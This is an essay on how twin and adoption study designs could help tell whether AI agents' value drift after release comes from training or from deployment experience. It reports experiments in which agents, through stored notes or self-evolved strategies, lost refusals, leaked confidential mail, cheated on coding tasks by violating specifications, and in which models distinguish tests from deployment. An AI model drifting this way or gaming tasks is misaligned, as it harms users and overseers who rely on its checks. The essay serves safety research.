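# What twin and adoption studies teach about finding the causes of value change in AI models

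## The question, and how far models resemble genotypes

Behavioural geneticists study why people and other animals behave differently from one another. For about a century they have tried to divide those differences into a part associated with genes and a part associated with environment. They rely heavily on twin studies, which compare identical twins with fraternal ones, and on adoption studies, which compare children with their biological and adoptive parents. AI developers now face a similar question. The values a model shows in its behaviour can shift after release, and the developer has to work out whether the shift came from training or from use.

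Suppose a company builds an agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out tasks on its own. Before release, the company gives it a value test, a fixed set of situations used to check, for example, whether it refuses harmful requests or asks before taking irreversible steps. The agent gets an acceptable score, then spends some months answering email and editing code for a customer, keeping notes from one session to the next. When the company repeats the test, the score is worse. The difference between the two scores is a value change.

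A compressed version of this has happened in the laboratory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent go through three rounds of software problems and distil strategies from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% with those strategies in its context, even though nobody had retrained the model in between. Newer models are susceptible too. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that notes from harmless coding chores raised the rate of unsafe actions in two of Anthropic's Claude models from under 1% to between 35% and 81%, depending on the model and the task.

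Two accounts could explain such a drop. One is that training left the agent with a trained disposition, a tendency already present in the model at release, and use merely brought it out. The first test could easily have missed this tendency, since it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The other is that the agent had no such tendency and its deployment experience created one. Deployment experience is everything a model meets after release that can alter its later behaviour: users, tasks, stored memories and further training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely benign motivations at the start can develop dangerous ones in deployment, so tests before release may not represent its later motivations.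 In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine a similar case to the one above, in which an "Agent-0" has a long-term memory that shifts its attitudes over months. They suspect that the general hypothesis behind their story, that aligned systems drift into misalignment after enough modifications, is probably false of current agents.

The right repair depends on the answer. If training produced the disposition, the company has to retrain the model. Wiping the agent's notes would help only temporarily, because every copy of the model has the same tendency and another customer's work may bring it out again. If use created the change, the company should instead alter the deployment, for example by restricting what the agent may write down or which notes it reads back.

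Shao and colleagues tried a remedy of each kind. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. For a different model, which had retrained itself on problems it had generated, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Neither system returned to its original level. Because the figures come from different models and different tests, we can't use them to tell which cause was larger. A remedy can also reduce a problem without acting on its cause.

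### How a model is made, and how it changes afterwards

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts the text badly. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but has not been trained specifically to follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers (instruction training), then have people judge its outputs and reward the ones they prefer (preference training).

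Developers try to instil acceptable values mostly at this second stage. How deeply it changes models is disputed. Based on earlier studies, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that it mainly changes style and leaves the underlying representations of values largely intact.

Along the way developers save the weights. Each saved set is a checkpoint, and a released model is a checkpoint that customers can run.

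After release, a change can be in a model's learned settings or in its context. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) writes the probability of an output X as P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and any other learned settings, and C is the context, the text given to the model at that moment. This gives three main routes of change.

- A long conversation alters the context, and the effect ends with the session.
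- Stored memory also works through the context, but it lasts. The agent writes notes to a file and its software loads them into later sessions. The weights stay as they were, even if the agent behaves differently for months.
- Further training alters the weights themselves. Developers often do this to keep a model up to date, and some agents train on data they have generated.

An agent also includes the software around its model, which can change too. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve how a coding agent produced its answers. The resulting procedure was to make three attempts and combine them, which looks harmless. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, again with the same weights.

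### Variance, variance share and heritability

Geneticists start with variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of the numbers' squared distances from their mean.

Suppose a company runs two checkpoints, A and B, each in a routine job and in a hostile one where users keep pushing for bad behaviour. After six months it records how far each checkpoint's value score has fallen in each job. A has lost 13 points in the routine job and 19 in the hostile one, while B has lost 1 and 7. The average loss is 10, the distances from it are 3, 9, 9 and 3, and the variance is (9 + 81 + 81 + 9) / 4 = 45.

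Checkpoint A's average loss is 16 and checkpoint B's is 4. Each is 6 points from the overall average of 10, so the variance between checkpoints is 6², or 36. The routine jobs average 7 and the hostile ones 13, each 3 points from the overall average, so the variance between jobs is 3², or 9. Together these make up the total variance of 45. The checkpoint's variance share, the fraction of the total variance associated with differences in checkpoint, is therefore 36/45, or 80%, and the job's share is 20%.

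Heritability is the same fraction for genes. It is a trait's genetic variance divided by its total variance in one population at one time.

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{V_{\text{genetic}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

The parts added up to the total because of how the example was set up. Both checkpoints did both jobs, so they had the same share of hostile users, and hostile users lowered each checkpoint's score by the same 6 points. Real data may not meet these conditions. In particular, the effect of an environment may depend on the genotype, which geneticists call gene-environment interaction. The total then includes a part that belongs to neither cause alone.

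### Why one model changed, and why some changed more

A variance share of 80% means that differences in training account for 80% of the variance in how many points these agents lost. It does not mean that 80% of A's 19-point loss came from its training. Suppose that the agents changed only through their stored notes. If the company deletes the notes, every score returns to where it was, since the weights never changed. All 19 points of A's loss therefore depended on its experience.

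The essay *Heritability* uses the number of arms people have to make the same point, that a cause everyone shares contributes nothing to the differences between them. Genes cause people to have two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because few people have a different number, and most of those who do have had an accident.

Experiments on agents show that explaining why a model changed can leave open why it changed more than another model. Liang and colleagues put five Claude models through ten harmless sessions of repairing out-of-date software tests and let each keep its own notes. They then set coding tasks that a model could pass only by violating the specification. Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of these tasks without notes and on 74% with them. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 4 percentage points, and Fable 5's rose from 18% to 19%. The notes explain why Opus 4.8 changed, since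 without them it cheated about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did. But the sessions can't fully explain why it changed more than Fable 5, since both models did the same kind of repair work.

Each model wrote its own notes, so the comparison may reflect differences in what the models record as well as in how they act on the record. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by writing the histories themselves and showing the same ones to seven models. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely most often and GPT-5 least.

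A company with one agent and one bad score wants to know why that model changed. Geneticists designed twin and adoption studies to find out why individuals differ. Knowing why models differ can help explain why one of them changed, but only with further assumptions about how the causes combine.

### Where the correspondence holds and where it is loose

To borrow the geneticists' designs at all, one has to decide what stands for what.

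| Behavioural genetics | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Checkpoint at release | It copies exactly, and later training can overwrite it |
| Environment | Deployment experience | Researchers can record it and replay it |
| Trait | Value score, or the change in it | The score depends on how the test frames the question |
| Population | The models and deployments under comparison | Developers chose which models to build |

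Comparing models to genotypes is an analogy. Researchers have used parts of it in experiments on training, but nobody appears to have published a full twin or adoption design for studying how a model's values change after release.

Some of the differences between models and genotypes help the experimenter. Even identical twins differ by a few hundred mutations, whereas a checkpoint can be copied exactly, any number of times. A researcher can send one copy into each of a hundred deployments and keep another unused for comparison. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) likens language models to the fruit flies of genetics, and reports training them on first-language and second-language histories that nobody could realistically impose on people. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes "controlled rearing", a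 method from animal research in which experimenters decide what a newborn chick gets to see, and applies the idea to the choice of training text. Both works concern experience during training rather than after release. Models can also give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs, so each copy needs more than one run.

Unlike a genotype, which stays much the same for life, a checkpoint may change. If a developer fine-tunes a released model on customer feedback, the supposed genotype has changed partway through the model's life. The simplest convention is to treat the checkpoint at release as the genotype and every later update as experience.

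A model's experience is also far easier to control than a child's. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters. The researchers gave an email agent 1,867 messages from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001, as the company headed for collapse. The agent's violations, such as leaks of confidential information, accumulated over time, but they also accumulated in a copy without memory, because the mail was growing in volume and sensitivity. Without that comparison, an increase caused by the mail would have been attributed to memory.

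To separate the two, the researchers reset the agent, replayed the first part of its history, gave it a fixed set of 40 test messages without letting it save them, and compared its replies with those of a memoryless copy. They repeated this with progressively longer stretches of history. Violations that they could trace to memory generally rose with the length of the history, though hardly at all in a design that favoured recent items. The rise mostly remained when they shuffled the order of events, which suggests that what an agent has stored matters more than the order in which it encountered the events. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar comparison between an agent with its accumulated memory and a reset one.

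Replay is limited because users respond to what an agent does, but a recording keeps their side of the conversation fixed. Playing A's history to B shows how B reacts to that history, which may not be the one B would have had.

The trait being measured is a weaker part of the analogy than it seems. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, sometimes with no setting and sometimes as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes held up, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Unlike a person's height, a value score apparently depends on the task around the question, so a company that tests its agent in one setting before release and in another afterwards may record a value change when neither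 the weights nor the notes have changed.

Populations of models also differ from the populations geneticists study, which mostly consist of people who exist for reasons unconnected with the study. Developers choose which models to build, and many of those models are closely related. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Any variance share depends on those choices. If the invented company had run a second copy of A in place of B, the variance between checkpoints would have been zero, and the checkpoint's share would have fallen from 80% to zero, even though A would still have lost 13 points in one job and 19 in the other.

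## Comparing identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and start life with the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home, so if identical twins resemble each other more in some trait than fraternal twins do, the obvious explanation is their greater genetic similarity. The German dermatologist Hermann Werner Siemens introduced this comparison in 1924, and later researchers used it to estimate heritability.

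### Three variance shares from two correlations

The method starts from a simple model, which geneticists call the ACE model, in which a person's score is the sum of a genetic part and two environmental parts. The letters stand for the share of the variance in scores that each part explains. A is the share from additive genetic effects, those that simply sum. C, for "common", is the share from the shared environment, the non-genetic influences that make people raised together more alike. E is the share from the nonshared environment, which includes everything non-genetic that makes people raised together differ, even chance and measurement error. The three shares add up to 1.

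Researchers measure the trait in many pairs and calculate a correlation for each kind of twin. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Under the model, the correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from what the twins have in common. Identical twins have all of the genetic part in common and fraternal twins have half of it, while both kinds have the whole shared environment in common. With MZ (monozygotic) for identical and DZ (dizygotic) for fraternal twins, this gives

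$$r_{MZ} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes C and leaves half of A, so researchers double the difference. The other two shares follow:

$$A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}) \qquad C = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ} \qquad E = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

Suppose that identical twins correlate 0.50 on a questionnaire about values and fraternal twins correlate 0.30. Then A is 2 × 0.20, or 0.40, C is 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10, and E is 0.50. Small errors matter because of the doubling. If the fraternal correlation were really 0.25, A would rise to 0.50 and C would fall to zero, so the family home would seem to make no difference.

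### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

The formulas depend on several assumptions, and when one of them is false the error usually has a predictable direction.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Error in A | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples are no more alike genetically than strangers | Fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants | Too low | Too high |
| Identical twins have exactly the same genes | New mutations make them differ a little | Slightly too low | Slightly too high |
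| Genetic effects simply add | Fraternal twins share less than half of the genetic influence | Too high | Too low |
| Genes and shared environment do not interact | The formulas count the interaction as genetic | Too high | None |
| Both kinds of twins have equally similar environments | Identical twins are more alike partly because of how people treat them | Too high | Too low |
| Identical twins influence each other no more than fraternal twins do | Identical twins copy or help each other more | Too high | Too low |

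Some of these errors are modest. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) calculates the error that arises when spouses resemble each other, using an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.14 between spouses in the genetic variants that predict education. If the correlation were the same for variants that affect earnings, fraternal twins would share 57% of the genetic influence instead of 50%, and the heritability of earnings would be 16% higher than the usual formula gives.

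Interactions between genes can distort the estimates more. A variant may matter only in people who also carry a particular second variant. *Heritability* points out that fraternal twins share about half of their variants but only about a quarter of the pairs of variants. If such pairs accounted for half of a trait's variance and chance for the rest, identical twins would correlate 0.50 and fraternal twins 0.125. The formulas would give an A of 0.75 and a C of −0.25, although the trait has no additive genetic effects and a variance share can't be negative. The essay argues that such interactions are important for personality, mental health and many aspects of behaviour.

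*How to estimate heritability* describes a variant of the model for researchers who suspect non-additive genetic effects. This variant replaces C with D, the share due to those effects. Researchers who use it have to assume that the shared environment has no effect, because two correlations are not enough to work out A, C and D together.

Even when the assumptions hold, C can include effects of the parents' genes. These genes affect the home parents provide, and if both kinds of twins experience that home in the same way, the model counts the effect as shared environment.

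### Twin studies of values, and a dispute in AI alignment

Twin studies have found genetic influence on nearly every trait studied, including values. Card and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 2,748 twin studies, in which heritability averaged 0.47 across the 292 studies of cognitive traits and 0.31 across the 35 studies of social values. If the studies' assumptions held, about a third of the variation in social values within these populations was associated with genetic differences.

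*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of human values. It sorts the values into four broad groups that form two opposed pairs: concern for others versus the pursuit of one's own success and power, and openness to change versus attachment to tradition and security. It also discusses a possible conflict between the twin results and research on value socialisation, the process by which parents and others pass on values. If children largely absorbed their parents' values, we would expect a large C.

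Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems acceptable goals, began discussing twin results because they disagreed about where human values come from. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed "shard theory". They argued that human values are habits of thought set off by particular situations, and that people learn these habits, with the genome supplying only fairly crude reward circuitry to start the process. They also assumed that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. If they were right, how people acquire values might be a useful guide to how an AI system would acquire them in training.

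Later that year, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this was close to a "blank slate" view and that behavioural genetics had refuted it. He noted that political values are about 40% heritable, that researchers have found genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions and vegetarianism, and that the family home seems to matter relatively little. He also pointed out that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. He read shard theory as predicting a fall, because genes would set up the reward system before birth and learning would take over afterwards.

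Steven Byrnes, who later wrote *Heritability*, replied that he found twin studies compelling and still believed that people learn most of what they want. He reconciled the two by proposing that people inherit different reward functions, the innate systems that make some experiences more satisfying than others. People with similar reward functions will tend to arrive at similar ideas and ways of life, but this takes time. A child with an inborn sympathy for authoritarian ideas can't become an authoritarian before hearing authoritarian arguments. By adulthood she will have heard many, and they will have appealed to her more than to most people. On this account, heritability should rise with age, even though people learn the ideas themselves.

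Byrnes has the stronger argument. Miller himself stressed that behavioural genetics explains variation between people, not how traits develop, so a heritability of 40% can't show whether genes wire a value into the brain or make it easier to learn. Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for most traits, including values. Miller's evidence counts against the stronger claim that people differ in their values only because their experiences differ, but neither Pope nor Byrnes held that view.

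The same distinction applies to AI models. Suppose one checkpoint's values change more than another's across many deployments. Training may have given the first checkpoint an undesirable value that took time to show, or only a readiness to pick up such a value from its users. Either would be a trained disposition, present in the weights at release. But a test before release might catch a value the model already has, while it would reveal a readiness to acquire one only if it included the right experience.

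### The equal-environments assumption

Critics of twin studies have focused on the equal-environments assumption. Under this assumption, people do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, in ways that affect the trait being studied, merely because they are identical.

The assumption is narrower than its name suggests. Parents may dress identical twins in matching clothes, but this doesn't bias a study of height because clothes don't affect height. The assumption also allows some differences in treatment that do affect the trait. *Heritability* gives the example of children whose genes make them strong-willed. Their parents respond by being stricter, and the strictness makes the children anxious as adults. Identical twins are more often both strong-willed or both easy-going, so they get more similar treatment than fraternal twins do. This does not violate the assumption,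 because each child's own genes provoked the treatment, and heritability by definition includes effects of genes that pass through other people.

We can use the earlier correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 to see how much a violation would matter. If being treated as a matching pair adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, they would correlate 0.45 without it, and the correct value of A would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. The error in A is twice the error in the correlation. A would be zero only if special treatment accounted for the entire difference of 0.20 between the two correlations.

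Researchers can test the assumption by using parents' mistakes about whether their twins are identical. Many parents of identical twins believe that their children are fraternal, often because someone misinformed them. In *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors are not Affected by Their Beliefs About Their Twins' Zygosity*, the parents of 220 of 749 identical pairs (29%) believed this when the twins were eight months old. If identical twins are alike because their parents treat them as identical, the misclassified pairs should be less alike than the others. Studies of a range of psychological traits have found that they are about equally alike. One study asked adult twins which kind they were, and the identical pairs had more similar eating habits than the fraternal pairs, whatever they believed.

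Identical twins may also have more, or less, similar environments before birth than fraternal twins do. Some identical pairs share a single chorion, the outer membrane around the embryo, and others have one each. *Chorionicity and Heritability Estimates from Twin Studies* compared these two groups on many traits and found the assumption of equal prenatal environments largely tenable. The researchers also had to consider errors in sorting the twins. If the true correlation were 0.40 in both groups, such errors alone would produce correlations of 0.374 and 0.395, a small difference that could be mistaken for an effect of the womb.

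The tests on misclassified twins, however, can detect only the effects of what parents believe, so they can't rule out effects of looking alike. Twins whose parents wrongly think they are fraternal still look almost exactly alike. Teachers may confuse them, relatives may buy them the same presents, and they may end up with the same friends. *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method* makes a related objection about schizophrenia. Twin researchers have checked whether identical twins who look or dress more alike are also more alike in their diagnoses, but nobody has linked dress to schizophrenia. Researchers would need to ask whether identical twins share more of the adversities that plausibly matter, such as mistreatment by others, than fraternal twins do.

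### Whether to abandon the method

Jay Joseph, a longstanding critic of twin research, considers the problem fatal. In *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method* (2026), he argues that researchers should stop using the method for behaviour and psychiatric conditions, and should reevaluate and probably reject its heritability estimates. He traces the method to the eugenics and German "racial hygiene" movements, in which Siemens was a major figure, but accepts that its origins don't make it invalid. His case centres on the equal-environments assumption, which originally held that identical and fraternal pairs grow up in roughly equal environments. He says twin researchers made this assumption without qualification from the 1920s to the mid-1960s, and only later redefined it.

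In *The Long-Disputed Science of Twin Studies*, an article for Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, Joseph says the only valid test is whether identical and same-sex fraternal twins grow up in roughly equal environments. He thinks they almost never do, and that we can therefore learn nothing about genes from the greater resemblance of identical twins.

The best reply is that unequal treatment inflates heritability only if it changes the trait, and researchers have struggled to find treatment that does. *Heritability* cites a 2000 review by the behavioural geneticists Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron, which looked at measured differences between siblings in parenting, friends, teachers and birth order. None of these differences had a detectable effect on how the siblings turned out. If large differences in parenting have little effect, the extra similarity in how parents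 treat identical twins should also have little effect. Researchers have also tested the assumption in more than 60 studies. Methods that don't rely on it also find heritability. *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (Turkheimer, 2026) discusses a DNA-based study of 500,000 pairs of siblings, which found most of its 14 traits to be heritable.

This is enough to reject Joseph's conclusion that the comparison has no genetic meaning, but not enough to confirm the usual figures. Measures of parenting and friendship are crude, and a null result may mean that researchers measured the wrong things, which was the objection in the case of schizophrenia. *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer, who finds the assumption reasonable but advises readers not to obsess over the second decimal of a heritability estimate.

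For social outcomes, heritability estimates may be uncertain even in the first decimal place. In *The Equal Environments Assumption in the Postgenomic Age*, Conley and Rauscher, who also used misclassified twins, note that the economist Arthur Goldberger showed in 1979 that he could get estimates of IQ's heritability from zero to nearly one by changing his assumptions about how genes and environments are related.

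### Twins who work for the same firm

Card and colleagues could partly observe the problem in a study of 44,500 pairs of American twins born between 1983 and 1990, using census records and employer-reported earnings. The records did not show which pairs were identical, but they did show each twin's sex, and opposite-sex twins are always fraternal. The researchers estimated that 58.7% of the 31,500 same-sex pairs were identical.

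The researchers could not just compare same-sex with opposite-sex twins, because some families prepare sons and daughters for work differently, which would make same-sex twins more alike for reasons unrelated to genes. Same-sex twins correlated 0.543 in earnings and opposite-sex twins 0.317, a difference of about 0.227. To correct for the effect of sex, the researchers subtracted the difference between same-sex and opposite-sex pairs of ordinary siblings, which was 0.121. This left about 0.105 for the extra genetic similarity of the identical twins. Only 58.7% of the same-sex twin pairs were identical, and fraternal twins already share half of the genetic part, so the researchers divided by 0.587 × 0.5 and got a heritability of 0.36.

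They then split earnings into a part that a worker takes from job to job and a part that depends on the employer, since some firms pay all their workers more than other firms do. Heritability was 0.40 for the worker's part and 0.21 for the employer's part. The second figure was about twice what they could explain by better-paying firms hiring more capable people.

One explanation is that some twins work together. In 11.4% of the same-sex twin pairs, both had worked for the same firm, compared with 5.7% of ordinary same-sex siblings and 3.8% of opposite-sex twins. One twin may have recommended the other for a job, or they may have wanted to stay together. Two people at the same firm have the same employer's part in their earnings, which the formula counts as genetic influence. When the researchers left out all pairs with a common employer, the heritability of the employer's part fell from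 0.21 to 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. The heritability of earnings as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

Card and colleagues regard the lower figures as the better estimates, but add that even these may be too high, because twins could influence each other's education in the same way. The lower figures could also be too low, because two people with similar abilities and interests might choose the same employer independently, and leaving out such pairs removes some real genetic resemblance. The fall from 0.21 to 0.07 therefore shows how much the estimate depends on these pairs, but not exactly how much of their resemblance is social.

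Other models of social outcomes give much lower heritabilities. Bingley, Cappellari and Tatsiramos (2023), in *On the Origins of Socio-Economic Inequalities*, added the spouses and children of Danish twins to the analysis, which let them test and relax several standard assumptions. Environments that relatives share to differing degrees explained half of the variance in years of schooling, and genes explained only 9%. The figures for earnings were similar. This result also depends on a model of how families work, but the gap between 9% and more than 30% is too large to ignore.

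Adding relatives does not always solve the problem either. Gusev (2024) explains in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* that if parents pass on culture at the same rate as genes, so that each step between relatives halves the resemblance, researchers cannot tell the two apart in families that live together. They then need families separated by adoption or fostering.

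### Copies of a checkpoint as twins

A twin study of value change in models might follow the human method, with copies of a checkpoint standing in for identical twins. Finding an equivalent of fraternal twins is harder.

The doubling in the formula comes from the fact that fraternal twins share half of the variants on which people differ. Biology guarantees this, since each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If related models shared some other fraction R of what matters for their values, the formula would be

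$$A = \frac{r_{\text{copies}} - r_{\text{relatives}}}{1 - R}$$

When R is one half, this is the usual doubling. But no rule gives the value of R for two models that a company built from the same base model and then post-trained differently. Suppose copies correlate 0.50 in their value change and these related models correlate 0.30. If R is 0.2, then A is 0.25, and if R is 0.6, then A is 0.50. The same data could therefore mean that training explains a quarter of the differences or half of them. Trhlik and colleagues argue that post-training mainly changes style, which would suggest a high R, but their argument does not provide a number, and R could well differ between honesty and caution.

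An experimenter who can copy a model doesn't need an equivalent of fraternal twins. Geneticists need them only because identical twins usually grow up together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of genes and home. A company can send each copy to a different deployment, chosen at random. Apart from influences that every deployment shares, only the checkpoint can then make the copies alike, so their correlation equals the checkpoint's share of the variance and doesn't need to be doubled. In the invented case of two checkpoints and two jobs, the checkpoint's share was 80%, so copies of the same checkpoint in independently chosen jobs would have a correlation of 0.80.

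Comparing copies can also separate chance from experience, which twin studies combine in E. Suppose the company gives several copies the same recorded history, and the copies correlate 0.95. The 0.05 shortfall from a perfect correlation is due to chance, because models can respond differently to identical inputs. If copies in randomly chosen deployments correlate 0.80, the further drop of 0.15 is due to the deployment and any interaction between deployment and checkpoint.

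The same approach can divide up the effects of training itself. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, which developers control with a number called a seed. A developer could pretrain several base models with different seeds, then fine-tune each one several times, again with different seeds. Fine-tuned models from the same base model would share only their pretraining seed, beyond what all the models share. If they correlated 0.30 on a value test, the pretraining seed would account for 30% of the variance. This would describe the models at release, however, so the developer would have to repeat the test after deployment to learn about value change.

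Without random assignment, copies are much worse than twins for separating the effects of a checkpoint from those of its environment. The operator, the business that deploys the model, usually gives every copy the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. The copies often serve the same kind of user and may read from the same store of notes. In the invented case, if the company always compared two copies in the same job, both would lose the same number of points and their correlation would be 1. A careless analyst would conclude that the checkpoint explained all the variance, when a fifth of it was associated with the job. This severely violates the equal-environments assumption, since operators treat the copies alike because they are the same model.

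Copies can influence each other too. If one agent writes an unsafe shortcut into shared notes and another adopts it, their values will seem to have changed in parallel, much as working for the same firm can make twins' earnings more alike. The company can prevent this by giving each copy its own memory and blocking messages between them. It could also compare connected copies with isolated ones. This would be better than dropping the pairs that had been in contact, because it would measure the influence without discarding copies that had become similar independently.

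Finally, a company can improve on the test with misclassified twins by assigning the wrong labels at random. Parents' mistakes are not random, since identical twins who look less alike are presumably easier to mistake for fraternal ones. Users may treat a model differently because of its name, for example by pushing harder against one with a reputation for strictness. If users consent to a blind comparison, the company could show them a randomly chosen name instead of the real one. If the value change follows the name, users' expectations caused at least some of it. But like the human test, this would detect only the effects of what users believe. A strict model still gives strict answers under another name, and users will respond to those.

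## Adoption studies and swapped training data

In most families, the parents who pass on their genes to a child also provide the child's home. If conservative parents have conservative children, the children may have inherited a temperament that suits conservative views, or they may have learned the views at home. Twin studies try to separate these explanations by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who are less genetically similar but grow up in the same kind of home. An adopted child has genes from one set of parents and a home from another, so resemblance to the birth parents suggests a genetic influence, and resemblance to the adoptive parents suggests an influence of the home.

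AI researchers can run something like an adoption study by training a base model on data that developers used for a different model. Two published experiments have roughly this form, and a third study gave one agent's accumulated memory to another model. None of the three was designed to study how values change after release.

### Genes from one family, a home from another

Under the ACE model, each correlation in an ideal adoption study measures a single influence. A child shares half of the relevant genetic variants with each birth parent, while two unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive family share only the home. This gives

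$$r_{\text{birth parent, child}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A \qquad\qquad r_{\text{adoptive siblings}} = C$$

If a trait correlated 0.20 between birth mothers and the children they gave up for adoption, its heritability would be 0.40. If it correlated 0.10 between adoptive siblings, the shared environment would explain 10% of its variance. Neither estimate relies on the equal-environments assumption, because neither uses twins.

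Many adoption studies have no data on the birth parents, so they compare adoptive families with ordinary ones. Suppose each extra point on the parents' attitude score goes with an extra 0.5 points for their children in ordinary families, but only 0.2 in adoptive families. Adoptive parents can influence their children only through the home, so researchers attribute 0.2 to the home and the other 0.3 to what ordinary parents passed on before birth. That 0.3 may not all be genetic, because the birth mother also provides the womb. It also includes some effects of early care, because children are rarely adopted on the day they are born.

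Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families to find out whether parents still influence their children's politics after the children have grown up. A long-running Minnesota project had recruited the families when the children were teenagers. The adoptees had joined their families at an average age of almost five months, and the offspring were over 30 by the time of this study. The researchers measured seven attitudes in parents and offspring and fitted a model in which each parent could influence a child through genes, the home, or both.

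The study found that both parents influenced most of the seven attitudes, both genetically and through the environment they provided. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the parental environment mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. The influence of the parental environment is more surprising, because twin studies have tended to find that the shared home has little lasting effect on adults' attitudes. Twin studies can easily miss such an effect, for example when the equal-environments assumption fails. Adoptive parents and children have no genetic tie that could hide the home's influence in this way.

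Where records cover both sets of parents, researchers can compare their influence directly. *It Runs in the Family* looked at who stood for political office among Swedish adoptees. Those whose parent had been a candidate were 5 percentage points more likely to stand, which is a lot when only 2.27% of people stood. Birth parents and adoptive parents contributed about equally to this difference. A study of turnout, *Prebirth factors, postbirth factors, and voting*, found that the adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote, so the two influences are not always additive.

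A stricter design includes every combination of birth parent and rearing parent. Animal researchers do this by cross-fostering, which means swapping newborns between mothers of two strains. Capron and Duyme (1989), in *Assessment of effects of socio-economic status on IQ*, found French adoptees with all four combinations of high- or low-status birth parents and high- or low-status adoptive homes. IQs averaged about 12 points higher among adoptees raised in high-status homes, and about 15 points higher among those with high-status birth parents.

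Both effects are large, but the study was tiny, with ten or fewer children in each cell. It is also a poor guide to variance shares, because the researchers selected families from near the top and bottom of the social scale and left out the middle, where most families are. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it also makes status look more important to differences in IQ than it is in the whole population.

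### How adoption studies go wrong

Adoption agencies do not usually place children at random. They may try to match child and family, for instance by placing the children of educated mothers with educated couples. This selective placement makes the influence of both the birth parents and the adoptive parents look stronger than it is. Suppose that the birth parents' true effect on a trait is 0.30, the adoptive parents' is 0.20, and matching produces a correlation of 0.25 between the two sets of parents. The child's correlation with the birth parents will then be 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.35, because the children of high-scoring birth parents tend to grow up in high-scoring homes. The correlation with the adoptive parents will be 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.28.

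Researchers can correct for matching on the traits they measured in both sets of parents. For other traits, they need adoptions in which matching was impossible or unlikely. Most of the Minnesota adoptees came from abroad with little information about their birth families, which would have made matching difficult. Friedman's *Nature vs Nurture* describes a better case, in which an agency in the 1970s randomly assigned a large number of Korean-American children to adoptive families. Any link between the families' characteristics and how the children turned out therefore had to come from the environment.

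AI companies would face the same problem if they only observed models in use. Customers choose models for particular jobs, so banks may pick a model with a reputation for caution, while a more compliant one is used to write fiction. If the values of the model writing fiction shift more, either the model or the job could be the cause. An experimenter can avoid this problem by testing each model in all the jobs.

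Adoptive homes also vary less than homes in general. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* explains that people often can't adopt unless they meet standards of financial security, mental health and marital stability. Discover's *Some non-effects of adoption* quotes a comparison of 409 adoptive and 208 other families from the Minnesota project. The adoptive parents varied 41% less than the other parents in a group of problems that includes addiction and antisocial behaviour, and 18% less in socio-economic status.

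If homes vary less, they explain less of the variance. Suppose that across all families the home contributes 20 of 100 units of variance. Cutting the home's contribution by 18% leaves 16.4 out of 96.4, or 17%, and cutting it by 41% leaves 11.8 out of 91.8, or 13%. These changes are fairly small, and the Minnesota researchers found that the restriction had no effect on how alike adoptive siblings were in delinquency, drug use and IQ. A bigger problem is that adoption studies can't measure the effects of homes they don't include, such as violent households if agencies turn them all away.

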